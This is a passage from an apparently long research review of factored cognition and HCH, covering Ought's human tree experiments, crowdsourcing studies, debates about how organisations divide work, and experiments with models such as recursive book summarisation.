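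Wentworth thought his story basically matched the organisers' results, and it does fit the low success rate, but other details differ. He remembered turns of about five minutes, though he was not sure, and they actually lasted ten. The organisers do not mention a lone solver, and they describe a puzzle called Prize Strings that players solved in three attempts by quickly building on earlier work. At least one of the four solutions therefore seems to have been a joint effort, though it took no more than 30 minutes, which was within the range expected of one person. The other three could have happened the way Wentworth says. If they did, they reflect one volunteer's skill at Project Euler and are not evidence about decomposition.

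Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, predicted poor results before anyone played. He guessed that a relay would take more than 50 times as long as he would alone on one of the harder puzzles, or over 250 hours of work in 1,500 turns. He thought a 45-minute puzzle was much more feasible, but even there he found it plausible that the fifth person would ignore the first four, work out the answer, and leave later players to program it. Even Shah, who was more optimistic about factored cognition than Wentworth, expected Relay to go poorly, so a bad result should not have changed either of their views much. Ten minutes was very short for these puzzles, and Shah said he would have expected significantly more from 30-minute turns.

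Relay also differs from HCH in that its players see the original puzzle and work one after another, while a worker in a tree sees only a subquestion. The organisers said that Relay would matter less if this kind of separation turned out to be what made factored cognition work.

### From producing answers to judging them

Mosaic, Ought's app for trees of questions, did enforce the separation. In each of the seven early sessions, seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit that studies AI alignment) and similar organisations met online for an hour. In all but one session, they answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, usually with 90 seconds per workspace.

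The participants were unusually well prepared, but they solved only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought blamed the one-hour limit and was confident that the same people could learn to answer such questions reliably with more practice and more time per question. Overall, Ought found that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", though it suspected that the sessions had not yet reached the hardest part of the problem. Even a tree that got every answer right would have been at least six times slower than one person.

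In March 2019 Ought switched from studying factored generation, in which the tree produces an answer, to factored evaluation, in which the tree judges answers that someone else has produced. For example, instead of listing the nouns in a sentence, participants would judge which of two proposed answers, "dog" or "cat", is better.

Ought had several reasons for the switch. If experts or a machine learning system trained in the ordinary way can already answer a question well, there is no need to reproduce that ability from small pieces. Checking an answer is also often easier than finding one. For example, people who could never complete a Sudoku can still confirm that a completed one is right.

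Another reason was that any interesting task needed an enormous tree, so the experimenters had begun to leave the easy branches to fully informed oracles. Somebody then had to decide which branches were hard, and the natural choice was an opponent who wins by finding a place where decomposition fails. An experiment with such an opponent is already close to factored evaluation.

The last reason concerned training. A tree that generates answers produces examples for a model to imitate. If the model cannot imitate them exactly, its developers need a way to judge which of two imperfect imitations is closer to what they wanted. A tree that evaluates answers does this directly by scoring them.

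This change was sensible for Ought's purposes, but it also changed the hypothesis being tested. If the people in a tree reliably picked the better of two expert answers, that would show that people with little context can supervise an expert. It would not establish the original factored cognition hypothesis, which was that such people could do the expert's work themselves.

### A game with one honest expert

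Ought built its new experiments around album reviews from the music magazine Pitchfork. A judge had to answer a question such as what the reviewer thinks of the album, under these rules:

- The judge can read at most 650 characters, so never the whole review.
- Two experts have read the review, and each proposes an answer. One is honest. The other is malicious and tries to get a wrong but plausible answer accepted.
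- The judge may ask up to six questions before choosing.
- Nobody can lie about what the review says at a given place, so quotations are always genuine.
- Both experts answer each of the judge's questions, and a different judge decides which of those two answers is honest, under the same rules.

The last rule makes the game a tree. Suppose one expert says the reviewer admires the album despite a dull second half, and the other says the reviewer considers it a failure with a few good songs. The judge might ask which sentence in the review best sums up the reviewer's opinion of the whole album. Each expert offers a sentence, and a second judge, who knows nothing else about the first dispute, chooses between them. That judge may ask further questions. The process ends only when judges are willing to choose without asking any.

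By October 2019, more than 60 people were spending a combined 150-plus hours a week on these experiments, so each week took about three times as many hours as all of Relay. But Ought wrote that it had not shown that the method worked reliably, even for album reviews.

The trees had become unmanageable again. In an extreme case, one ran for more than two months. Twenty-two people worked through 195 assignments on 42 subquestions, and nobody ever reached a decision on the original question. It is easy to see how this happens. If every judge uses all six questions and the questions go three levels deep, one album review needs

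1 + 6 + 36 + 216 = 259

judges.

Ought responded with a version called Most Interesting Branch, in which the two experts agree on one path down the tree and accept each other's answers everywhere else. With three levels of questions, this reduces the number of judges needed from 259 to 4. But the honest expert now has to know which branch will expose the lie. In debate, an honest debater sometimes cannot tell, which causes the obfuscated arguments problem.

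Ought had also hoped that good tactics would emerge if it set the rules, gave people feedback and let them try to win. They did not. Players found tricks that suited Pitchfork reviews and this set of rules, whereas Ought wanted methods that would carry over to open-ended questions. The more general proposals mostly told the judge what to ask for:

- **Claim validation:** Split each answer into separate claims and have the experts argue over the evidence for each.
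- **Malicious credences:** Ask both experts how likely each answer is to be the better one and which parts of it might mislead.
- **Procedure first:** Ask the experts what procedure the judge should use to decide, then follow it. Christiano and the Ought researcher William Saunders suggested this one.
- **Factored justification:** Have the experts write out a complete argument in a standard format at the start, then check the two arguments.

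None of these was enough by itself. Ought decided to have a few people with some background in probability and logic work on strategies full time, and to test those strategies on single-layer trees before building anything larger. It had also seen the malicious expert win undeservedly because careful participants misread a question or a passage, so from then on it wanted several people to do each piece of work.

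### Judging one step of an argument

In January 2020, Saunders and five colleagues at Ought reported the last experiment, which applied these lessons. An expert laid out the whole argument in advance, as in factored justification, and judges no longer asked questions. The trees stayed small enough to finish.

The expert read a randomly chosen Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false, and this judgment served as the answer key. The same expert then used subclaims and quotations from the review to make the best available case for the claim, even if it was false. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

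Each claim came in three versions. At depth 0 the judges saw only the claim. At depth 1 they saw the claim with quotations for and against it. At depth 2 the argument had two layers. Some judges saw the claim and its subclaims and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was. In a debate, by contrast, a judge usually sees the entire exchange before deciding.

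At least four people judged each step, giving a probability from 0% to 100%. Ought combined their answers by ordering them from lowest to highest and taking the value a fixed part of the way up, called a percentile. For example, the 25th percentile of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% is 17.5%. A step passed if the result was above a chosen threshold. A claim counted as true only if every step passed, so its score depended on its weakest step.

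The main analysis covers 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false, with 2,722 judgments. Ought cared most about not accepting false claims, so at each depth it looked for settings that accepted as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true. The best settings gave these results:

| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
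| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.69 |

The first two rows include two extra claims that lacked enough judgments at depth 2. Rejecting every claim would have scored 0.51, and people who guessed from the claim alone were right about only 20 of 51 claims. The judges therefore had almost no basis for deciding until they saw some evidence.

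The experts' own opinions define the right answers here, so an expert scores 1 automatically. The share of the gap between depth 0 and the experts that depth 2 recovered is

(0.69 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) ≈ 0.31

and depth 1 recovered about 0.22. A true-or-false verdict on a film review is about as easy a target as one could pick, and people who saw a few hundred characters at a time closed less than a third of the distance.

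The improvement from depth 0 to depth 2 could be due to chance, since it is only about one and a half times its standard error if we treat the two scores as independent. Depth 2 beat depth 1 by less than five points, and Ought said that its results do not show whether the two really differ. This comparison is important for factored cognition because a judge at depth 1 reads some quotations and decides, with little or no decomposition. Only an advantage for depth 2 would show that splitting the argument helped.

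### Settings chosen after the fact

Ought chose the percentile and threshold separately for each depth after seeing the data, and did not check them on new claims. Such a search will find some settings that look good by luck. In the depth-0 row, for example, the judges knew nothing useful, but the chosen settings accepted two claims, both true, which gave a perfect score on the measure Ought cared about most.

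The settings also varied widely. At depth 0, a claim passed if the 72nd percentile was above 59%. At depth 2, the 1st percentile had to be above 23%, so in effect a claim failed if any judge of any step gave it less than about 23%. Under that rule, each additional judge made a claim more likely to fail, and the number of judges per step was not fixed.

With other settings, the same depth-2 judgments give much weaker results:

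| Percentile and threshold | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | Accuracy | Share of the gap recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st, 29% | 90% | 38% | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 25th, 50% | 60% | 50% | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| 50th, 75% | 60% | 25% | 0.55 | 0 |

The last column again uses the depth-0 score of 0.55. Someone designing the experiment in advance might well have chosen the middle row and reported that the method recovered about a tenth of the gap.

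The results were so sensitive because the judges disagreed widely about the same step. Some of this disagreement was noise, which averaging over more judges could remove. But for most steps the average judgment was above 50%, even when the expert knew the claim was false. The judges tended to believe what they read, and averaging doesn't correct an error they share. This is presumably why the best settings at depth 2 used only the judgment of the most sceptical judge.

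Judges who saw only a fragment of an argument could sometimes spot a bad step. When Ought took the 25th percentile of the judgments for each step, ten of the 49 arguments had a step below 25%, and nine of those ten supported false claims. This measure missed the other 16 false claims. Some true claims struck everybody as obviously true, but no false claim struck everybody as obviously false.

Other weaknesses were harder to quantify. Ought's staff wrote the claims, knew the experiment's purpose, and were told to pick claims that suited a depth-2 argument. Some judges at depth 2 also had up to 200 more characters to read than those at depth 1, although part of the extra text was boilerplate. Many people judged several steps of the same argument, though Ought asked them to report when they had already learned too much and excluded those judgments. Ought acknowledged nearly all these problems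 and presented the experiment as exploratory.

### Why the judges went wrong

Ought went through the mistakes one by one, using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It counted nine false claims that the judges had accepted and 12 true ones that they had rejected. (That makes 57% correct, slightly less than the 59% in its table for the same settings.)

In eight of the nine false claims, the judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The reviewer was actually pleased by the film's artistic treatment of history. The subclaims were that the reviewer stressed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. Together they seemed to prove the claim, but none of them ruled out the reviewer's real reason. The second expert could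 see that evidence was missing but could not point this out, because rebuttals could contain only quotations and the review has no sentence such as "this is not about politics".

Another false claim was that a group of activists in a film were high-school students. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called them kids and brats. A reader of the full review would realise this meant immature adults, since one of them has finished college, but the clues were scattered through the text and did not fit into a 200-character rebuttal.

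The judges rejected 12 true claims. The experts' mistakes in building the argument played a large part in eight of these rejections, and the evidence was ambiguous or indirect in six. For example, a review may spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film innovative without using the word, and no short quotation conveys what the paragraphs show together.

Ought thought that simpler steps, a second opinion on each claim, and rebuttals in the form of arguments would prevent many of these errors, but it had not tried any of them. Such rebuttals would probably have helped with the Chinese film. The case of the two paragraphs is more worrying for factored cognition, because the meaning there comes from the passage as a whole. Ought expected larger trees to handle it.

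Larger trees would need much better judges, however. At depth 2 an argument had 4.2 steps on average, and 42% of the true claims passed them all. If steps fail independently, that corresponds to a pass rate of about 81% per step. Ought hoped that a depth-5 tree would one day be reliable. If each claim kept splitting into about 3.2 subclaims, such a tree would have

1 + 3.2 + 3.2² + 3.2³ + 3.2⁴ ≈ 152

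steps. Valid steps would then have to pass 99.4% of the time just to keep accepting 42% of the true claims. The weakest-step rule is the most fragile way to combine judgments, since it gives no credit for independent lines of evidence.

### What Ought did next

Ought ended its work on factored evaluation at the end of 2019 (Ought, 2020). It then built Elicit, which at first helped people make forecasts about questions with little data, such as whether a court will overturn a ruling.

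In *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020), Ought said it wanted to make good reasoning abundant, but "human work is too expensive" for that. People would do most of the thinking in Elicit at first, and machines would gradually take over. Ought still expected that going beyond human ability would require something like factored cognition, factored evaluation or debate, and it described all three as unproven. It stopped paying people to test the hypothesis while the main question was still open, and it didn't announce that the hypothesis had failed.

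Ought's list of its publications, *Updates*, has no report on trees of human workers after January 2020. Later entries cover a software library for factored cognition with language models, and Elicit, which became a research assistant that finds and summarises academic papers. When someone asked in August 2022 whether anybody was still researching factored cognition, Ought's staff were unsure about work outside Elicit but named interested researchers at New York University, OpenAI and DeepMind.

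In September 2023, Ought announced that Elicit had become a separate company with $9 million in funding and that most of Ought's staff had moved there (Ought, 2023). Ought expected to do very little for the next few years, but said it might resume its activities if Elicit made a profit for its investors.

### Other experiments with people

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have run another tree of questions with only human workers. There is less practical reason to do so now that the best AI models can solve Project Euler puzzles far longer than the ones in Relay, but a human tree would still be the most direct test of the hypothesis about people. None of Ought's experiments compared a practised team with one person given the same total hours, which is the comparison that would settle the most.

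Two other experiments are relevant to parts of the question. *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes a project, inspired partly by iterated amplification, in which a group tried to predict the conclusions of Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a researcher known for checking the claims in popular books. She picked ten claims from a history of the Industrial Revolution and spent three minutes on a first estimate of each. Forecasters then predicted what she would think after about 45 minutes of research on a claim. They did not know which claims she would study, so they had a reason to try hard on all of them. She researched eight, in six hours.

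The average prediction of nineteen forecasters from the organisers' own network scored about as well as giving a 70% chance to something that then happens. Her own first estimates, and the predictions of a second group of online crowdworkers, scored about as badly as giving it a 5% chance. The experiment tested fidelity, since the forecasters were predicting her opinion and not the truth. The result suggests that other people can sometimes predict what a person will conclude after slower thinking, which Ought's earlier project on slow judgments had failed to show convincingly.

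Asking the 19 forecasters cost an estimated 20% more than asking Van Nostrand, before counting the organisers' time. Before reaching her conclusions, she also read the forecasters' sources and factual points, with their opinions removed, and this may have pulled her towards their answers. The organisers added the crowdworkers as an afterthought and gave them less information. They did not consider the project a controlled experiment.

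*Deception Chess*, from November 2023, is closer to the game with album reviews, though it has no tree. A weak player called Alex played against a chess program with advice from three stronger players, two of whom were secretly trying to make him lose. He won, and reported that judging the advisers' suggestions was much easier than finding good moves himself. Ought had switched to evaluation partly because judging an answer can be easier than producing one.

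But Alex did not work out whom to trust. At the end he gave a 70% chance that Aphyer, one of the deceivers, was the honest adviser. Aphyer had planned to give good advice until Alex trusted him and then betray him, but the program played so badly that the game was decided before he could. Aphyer's one serious attempt at sabotage backfired. He invented a danger to talk Alex out of a strong-looking queen move, but a chess engine later showed that the danger was real. The organiser planned a longer series but arranged only two games.

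## Evidence from crowdsourcing and organisations

Years before Ought's experiments, computer scientists were dividing work among strangers on Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website that pays people to do small tasks. Most of these tasks are simple, such as labelling a photograph. Aniket Kittur and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University collected descriptions of 13,449 groups of tasks in February 2010 and found that the most common payment was three cents. They wanted the same workforce to do much larger jobs. Although they weren't trying to test HCH, they made a comparison that Ought never did, between a group and one person who was paid the same total.

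### An encyclopedia article by 36 strangers

In 2011 Kittur's team presented CrowdForge, a system with three kinds of task. In a partition task, a worker splits up the job. In a map task, a worker does one of the pieces, and in a reduce task, someone combines the results. For an article about New York City, one worker wrote an outline with headings such as "History" and "Geography". Other workers each submitted one fact for one heading, with a link to its source. More workers then turned the facts under each heading into a paragraph, and a program joined the paragraphs.

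The average article took 36 turns and cost $3.26, or about nine cents a turn. The researchers also paid eight people $3.05 each to write the whole article alone. Other workers then rated every article on a five-point scale. The five group articles averaged 4.01 and the eight solo articles 3.75, a difference of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05). The Simple English Wikipedia's article scored 3.95.

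This is a success for small pieces of work, but the researchers matched pay, not hours. Someone who gets $3.05 for an entire article has a good reason to stop early, and the solo articles were only about 60% as long as the group ones. A second task raises the same doubt. A group took 54 turns to make a chart comparing family cars, and earned $3.70 in total. The researchers could not get anyone to make such a chart alone, even for more than the whole group had earned, but that may only reflect how low the pay was.

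The fact-finders needed very little context, because someone can look up a fact about the city's history without knowing what the geography section says. Kittur's team then tried the harder task of turning a paper from the journal *Science*, about how social influence makes some songs popular, into a newspaper article. The team worked out the structure with two professional journalists, and the job took 262 pieces of work and cost about $100.

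To produce the opening sentence, workers were first asked to read the whole paper and identify its most important finding, which they could not do. They did better with just the abstract and a worked example from another paper. Raters, including a journalist and the paper's first author, scored the opening sentences between 1.25 and 6.25 out of 7. Descriptions of the research did worse, scoring between 1.8 and 4.4. None of the texts mentioned the important finding that songs' success was highly unpredictable, though the first author said that many professional reporters had missed it too.

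CrowdForge's workers wrote the outlines, but its designers fixed the stages in advance, so workers could split a piece further only if the designers had planned for it. One worker's bad outline spoiled one of the five New York articles. Merging several outlines helped. When workers combined three outlines into one for an article about an oil spill, other workers preferred the merged version 61% of the time.

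### Letting the crowd make the plan

Turkomatic, which Anand Kulkarni, Matthew Can and Björn Hartmann built at around the same time, is closer to an HCH tree. Its workers could solve a task or split it into simpler ones for other workers, who had the same choice. Plans that the crowd made alone were only partly successful, and quality improved substantially when the person requesting the work could watch and correct them. Hugh, at the top of an HCH tree, normally sees only the answers to his own subquestions, so he could not make such corrections.

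In the Knowledge Accelerator, software did the supervisor's job. *The Knowledge Accelerator* (2016) describes the system as a test of whether an overall view can emerge from people who each see only a part. Workers searched the web for material on questions such as how to unclog a bathroom drain. A machine-learning program sorted what they found, used it to assign new tasks, and worked out a structure for the final article.

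The team tried it on 11 questions. *Big Thinking in Small Pieces* (Spice, 2016), the university's announcement of the study, reports that paid reviewers rated the articles significantly higher than comparison web pages. These included Google's top five results and any source the workers had cited more than three times. The exception was travel, where Kittur thought the existing sites were probably too strong.

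Each article cost about $100. Workers earned $1 for five to ten minutes, according to *Crowd-augmented cognition* (2016), so $100 buys at most 100 turns, or roughly 8 to 17 hours of work. Comparing the articles with the work of one person who spends those 8 to 17 hours on the same question would be more informative about factored cognition than comparing them with good web pages, though those are a serious standard for quality. The answers also already existed online, so workers had to find, select and arrange them, but not discover anything.

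### Programming one function at a time

Programming is a harder case because the parts of a program depend on one another. *Microtask Programming* (LaToza, Towne and colleagues, 2014) describes CrowdCode, a system in which people write a program through tasks that take a few minutes each. A client describes the functions the program must offer and the kinds of data it uses. (A function is a piece of code that takes inputs and returns a result.) Each worker then sees one function or test and a description of what it should do.

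The client, the workers and the software all contribute to the decomposition. Workers can describe part of a function in plain words and leave it for someone else to finish, or ask for a new function by describing it. The software creates tasks as they become necessary. If someone adds an input to a function, for example, the software creates a task to update each piece of code that uses that function.

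Twelve people completed 265 tasks in 14.25 hours of work, or about three minutes per task. They wrote 480 lines of code in 16 functions, and 61 tests. *Microtask Programming*, by LaToza, Di Lecce and colleagues, reports that two small crowds using a later version wrote 490 lines and 149 tests. This version, in which workers also reviewed one another's contributions, took 1,008 tasks, nearly four times as many for about the same amount of code. Newcomers submitted their first piece of work within 15 minutes.

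Both studies asked whether the method could work at all. LaToza and colleagues do not expect it to save labour. They point out that if an open-source project grows from 20 contributors to 2,000, each contribution may take more hours, but the project gains 1,980 people who would otherwise have contributed nothing. This is a good reason to split up programming, but it does not support the idea that a tree can match an expert with the same total hours of work.

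CrowdCode's most relevant feature for factored cognition is how it handles bugs. In an early design, one search for a bug could cover several functions while other people kept changing them, which made it hard to tell whether anyone had found the bug. In the later version, a worker with a failing test can see what each of the other functions returned. If one of those results looks wrong, she replaces it with the correct value and runs the test again. If the test passes, her own function is fine. The software turns her correction into a new test of the other function. That test fails and becomes a task for someone else.

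The search therefore moves through the program one function at a time, and nobody has to understand the whole program. The Relay players never found a way to split up this kind of work. CrowdCode can split it up because every function has a description that lets a stranger work out what it should have returned. It handles only small libraries of such functions and leaves the overall design to the client.

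### What a paid crowd lacks

In the most successful of these studies, someone who understood the whole job did much of the hard work of splitting it up beforehand, or wrote software to split it. William Saunders, the Ought researcher, argued that HCH also needs such a person. He thought that picturing HCH as a crowd on Mechanical Turk gives people the wrong idea of why it might be safe.

In the crowd picture, a worker called Bob receives a question, thinks briefly and sends off some subquestions. The hope is that the whole system inherits Bob's good intentions and human way of reasoning. Saunders agreed that this might be safer than a computation with no people in it. But he found the system hard to trust as it grew, because Bob and his colleagues might deliberately or accidentally hand control to an unsafe process.

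Saunders therefore imagined a team of safety researchers led by Alice. In an extreme version, the team writes down 100 million possible questions, the subquestions to ask for each one, and computer code to combine the answers, so the system needs no people when it runs. In a more practical version, the team writes a manual, trains Bob to follow it, and tests many people like Bob until it understands what they will do. Saunders compared this to a school training a translator, who can correctly translate any ten-word English sentence into German even though no one could list all the translations.

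One reader objected that this gives up part of HCH's appeal, because Alice's team would have to foresee and solve every problem of reasoning in advance, which HCH did not require of researchers. Saunders partly agreed, but replied that Bob can still notice a typing error that would defeat a fixed list, although workers who see very little can't notice much.

His argument was about safety, but it also affects how much we can learn about ability from crowdsourcing. Someone who earns nine cents for an unfamiliar task is a poor substitute for Bob after weeks of training, so a crowd's failure to plan its own work, as sometimes happened with Turkomatic, is weak evidence against a trained tree. If a crowd succeeds by following stages that researchers refined over several attempts, much of the credit belongs to those researchers, who are in Alice's position.

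### The argument from companies

Companies provide much more experience of divided work than any study. In 2022 John Wentworth used that experience to argue that people are bad at splitting up problems that require thinking. He presented this as a deliberately one-sided statement of his intuitions and said his considered views were usually kinder. He guessed that the idea of splitting up such problems appeals mainly to people who have never worked in a company of more than a dozen people.

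Supporters of HCH usually reply that its workers would all be trying to help, unlike the staff of a real bureaucracy. Wentworth answered that most bureaucrats are decent people who are trying to help. He blamed bureaucracies' problems on a shortage of coordination and of interfaces, which are agreed descriptions of what one part of a job needs from another. CrowdCode's function descriptions are an example. A good interface lets people on either side work without talking to each other. Most work comes without interfaces, and designing them requires someone who understands both sides.

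An engineer who agreed with Wentworth said, from experience, that ten people can design a better product than any one of them could alone, but that they have to explain things to one another constantly until their understanding of the project largely overlaps. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser was to change an algorithm, and only a person who knew about both could see that. The engineer expected a project to collapse if 100 people, each with a tenth of the time, replaced the ten.

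Wentworth also described a business owner who doesn't know the law and needs a contract from a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants. He expected an owner who was also an expert in contract law to write a much better contract than the two of them together. He thought nobody had a general solution to this problem, although it is centuries old and solving it would be worth a lot of money. He had seen the same problem between product designers and programmers, and between mortgage sellers and their customers.

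This is plausible, but Wentworth gave no measurements of how much worse the pair's contract would be. Hugh and his copies also start with the same knowledge, unlike the owner and the lawyer. The analogy is closer once a copy has spent its turn reading contract law and has to explain to Hugh in a short message which clause he would regret.

Wentworth agreed that some work divides well, and gave assembly lines and competitive markets as examples. But he objected that a tree meant to solve alignment has to split every part of the problem, then every part of those parts. A single part that people cannot split without missing something crucial could ruin the whole.

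One critic replied that groups obviously achieve more than individuals. The critic said that almost all the start-ups backed by the investment firm Y Combinator that were sold or went public for more than $100 million had over 100 employees. Wentworth thought that success mostly leads to hiring, rather than the other way round, and recalled that Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. He added that 100 people can always match one person by letting one of them do the job. The hypothesis requires them to succeed when nobody does a large share of the work.

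Another commenter guessed, from a handful of mostly programming projects, that a team's output grows with the square root of its size. Ten workers would then produce about 3.2 times as much as one. This inefficiency alone would not defeat iterated amplification, because Christiano and colleagues thought that an improvement of 10% would give a model something to learn from. Wentworth's case depends more on whether problems have parts that nobody can split.

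### Shared aims and free labour

Wei Dai, who is fairly sceptical of HCH, questioned whether experience with companies applies to it at all. He had studied the economic theory of why firms exist and said that its models depend on people having different interests. Without that assumption, most of the inefficiencies in the models disappear, and it becomes puzzling why people form large firms instead of buying and selling one another's work. Copies of one person would have the same aims, and their labour would be free, so a tree could assign any number of them to coordination. He asked why this would not be enough.

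Wentworth had drawn a different lesson from the same theory. He thought that a major obstacle for organisations is working out which contributions led to a good or bad result, which economists call credit assignment. Employees do distort this to benefit themselves, but even honest colleagues often can't tell whose contributions mattered. Prices similarly give people a reason to economise and also carry information about what something is worth elsewhere. He had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing but still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

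A commenter described a shared house early in the Covid pandemic, where the housemates spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. They then switched to a charge of $1 for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. The housemates already trusted each other to be honest, but the charge removed most of the negotiation because each person could now see what an outing cost the others. Wei Dai accepted this and replied that selfish people would make the pricing even less efficient, since each would have a reason to misstate what something was worth.

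The same problem can arise in a finite tree. Suppose two workers could use the last 20 turns in a budget. One is estimating the construction cost of a transit system and the other its passenger numbers. Both want Hugh to make the right choice, but neither can see the other's work, so they don't know where the turns would do more good. In HCH they could both have as many turns as they liked. Wei Dai's point about free labour is therefore much weaker for any version that someone has to pay for than for the ideal.

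Unlimited labour doesn't solve credit assignment either. If a tree of 1,111 nodes gives a wrong answer, someone still has to find which node caused it, even if the workers share the same aims. More copies could investigate, but Wentworth thought designing good incentives and oversight for the tree was about as hard as alignment itself. He also expected workers to pass persuasive but false messages up the tree even when everyone meant well.

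Rohin Shah offered a different reason for optimism, which Wentworth accepted. A company has to train each employee in its procedures, so the work of training grows with the number of staff. If one model plays every worker, its developers can prepare an elaborate procedure once and use it for all of them. Wentworth said that if this advantage is what would make HCH work better than a company, it should be central to the proposals, and testing it on people should be a high priority.

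### What an experiment could settle

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving several practised teams the same tasks and the same total pay. In some teams, each member would be paid for their own pieces of the work. In others, all members would earn the same amount, based only on the final answer. A third group would share the reward in the same way, but its members could also bid for extra turns in an internal market, using a fixed allowance. The baseline would be one person working the same total hours as a team.

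If sharing the reward brought a team close to the baseline, that would support Wei Dai's view. If it made little difference but the market helped, Wentworth would be right that what's missing is information. If neither helped, the problem would probably be the decomposition itself. To test Shah's suggestion, the experimenters could also vary how long the teams trained with a procedure.

The evidence so far slightly favours Wentworth on incentives, because the Relay volunteers had no departments to defend and still left nine in ten puzzles unsolved. But they had hardly practised, so their results do not count against Shah's explanation. They were also different people rather than copies of one person, and a shared reward does not give people the same vocabulary and habits. The closest substitute for copies may be one person who answers all the subquestions in random order, weeks apart, after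 forgetting what they were for.

No such experiment could show that a problem is impossible to split, because a team that fails may only have missed the right decomposition. Success on one problem is also weak evidence that the next can be split. These limits matter because Wentworth and his critics disagree about what an experiment has to establish. Wentworth thinks a tree for alignment must handle every subproblem it meets, so it would fail if even a few were too hard to split, whereas a company that wants cheaper reports can give those few to one person.

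### When a machine checks every step

Wentworth was much more hopeful about splitting up mathematics than about splitting up anything that touches the real world. The proof that n³ − n is a multiple of 6 illustrates why. It uses the fact that one of any three consecutive whole numbers is a multiple of 3. This fact is an ideal interface because one person can prove it without any other context and another can use it without knowing how the proof works.

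Software can also check every step of such proofs when mathematicians write them in Lean, a language made for this purpose. This matters most for very long proofs, such as a hypothetical one with 10 million lines.

If people checked those lines with a one-in-a-million chance of missing a mistake in each, they would let through ten mistakes on average, and the chance of letting through none would be about one in 22,000. A proof checker rejects each invalid step immediately, so errors do not build up as the proof gets longer. A worker who is right only one time in ten needs ten attempts per step on average, but the nine failures leave no errors in the proof. Errors that all the workers share may stop them from finishing, but cannot make an invalid proof pass. The checker also solves much of the credit problem by showing exactly which step failed.

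A machine-checked proof is not evidence that an HCH tree of people with 15 minutes each could have found it. The checker can confirm that a set of lemmas proves a theorem, but somebody has to think of the lemmas first.

Someone also has to state precisely what they want proved, which is difficult outside mathematics. A programmer might prove, for example, that a program can never crash with a memory error, but the program could still be useless. Choosing between two transit systems is even harder to formalise. No one knows how to write "the better system for this city" in Lean, so the people weighing cost against noise would have to rely on one another's judgment.

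## Experiments with models in the tree

Trees of people are slow and expensive, so researchers have also put AI models in the nodes. With models, they can run thousands or even millions of turns. But a model that works well in a node may not think like any particular person, so its success is weaker evidence about HCH than success with people would be.

### Learning from decompositions alone

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification in 2018 with a hand-written program in place of the human expert H. They ran all the steps at the same time instead of in separate rounds. While the model X was learning, a second model, H′, learned to imitate H and produced the answers X was trained on. H′ has to learn only which subquestion to ask next and how to combine the answers, which takes much less data than learning the whole task. The system has to keep collecting examples of how H reacts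 to X's answers, because those answers are nonsense early in training and mostly right later.

Each step is very small. In one puzzle, a table assigns −1, 0 or 1 to strings of six binary digits, and the task is to add up the values of all strings that fit a pattern such as 0??1??, where a question mark can be either digit. H fills in the first question mark with 0 and then with 1, asks X for the two totals, and adds them. Computing the total from scratch would take a tree of 31 nodes. In training, H looks only one level down, because X has already learned to handle patterns with fewer question marks.

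Another puzzle is to find the shortest route through a network. Its decomposition breaks Kennaway's condition that every subquestion must be smaller than the question above it. To find the first stop on the way from x to y, H asks X the same question. H then gets a second candidate, either by asking again or by picking a random neighbour of x, and keeps whichever seems closer. This would never end if expanded as a tree, but it worked as a training method, presumably because H can check which points are linked and X's answers improve a little each time. So loops do not always make training fail, even though they can leave HCH with more than one solution.

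Amplification took about twice as much computation per question as ordinary training on correct answers, a modest increase for a method meant for tasks where nobody has the correct answers.

The researchers fixed the decompositions in advance, which is the main limit on the result. H never needed a new idea, and X could only learn what the rules already implied. They also chose the training questions so that every subquestion H might ask came up reasonably often. But a person comparing two transit systems could ask about almost anything, so the designers would have to work out which questions to train on.

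### Summaries of whole novels

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) brought people back into the process. The model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, could process only 2,048 tokens at a time (a token is a short word or part of a longer one), while the books it was trained on averaged more than 100,000 words, so a simple rule cut each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the whole book. At each node it also received the summaries of earlier parts of the book, so the branches were less isolated than those of an HCH tree.

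At first, people wrote example summaries for the model to imitate. Later they compared pairs of the model's summaries, and the model learned to write the kind they preferred. Comparing two summaries took about a third as long as writing one. People judged each summary only against the text the model had seen at that node, so they did not have to read the book. Without the tree, each training example would have cost more than 50 times as much.

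People did read the books for the final test. The team assigned two people to each of the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads. Each person wrote a summary, then rated the model's summaries and the other person's from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15% scored 5. Some human summaries got the same scores, but on average the model's were significantly worse, and many of them read like lists of events.

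Whole-book summaries also scored lower than summaries from any of the separate tasks, because mistakes further down the tree carried upward. A model trained only on the opening of each book (10 to 13 passages and the summary that combines them) did about as well as one trained on whole trees. The last model the team trained on whole trees was noticeably worse than the one before it.

Some errors came from the decomposition. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that this means a dance. The model was given only the passage and described it as a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues expected summaries to also miss a love or resentment that builds up through details too minor to appear in a chapter summary. Ought's judges had a similar problem with the film review whose point no short quotation conveyed.

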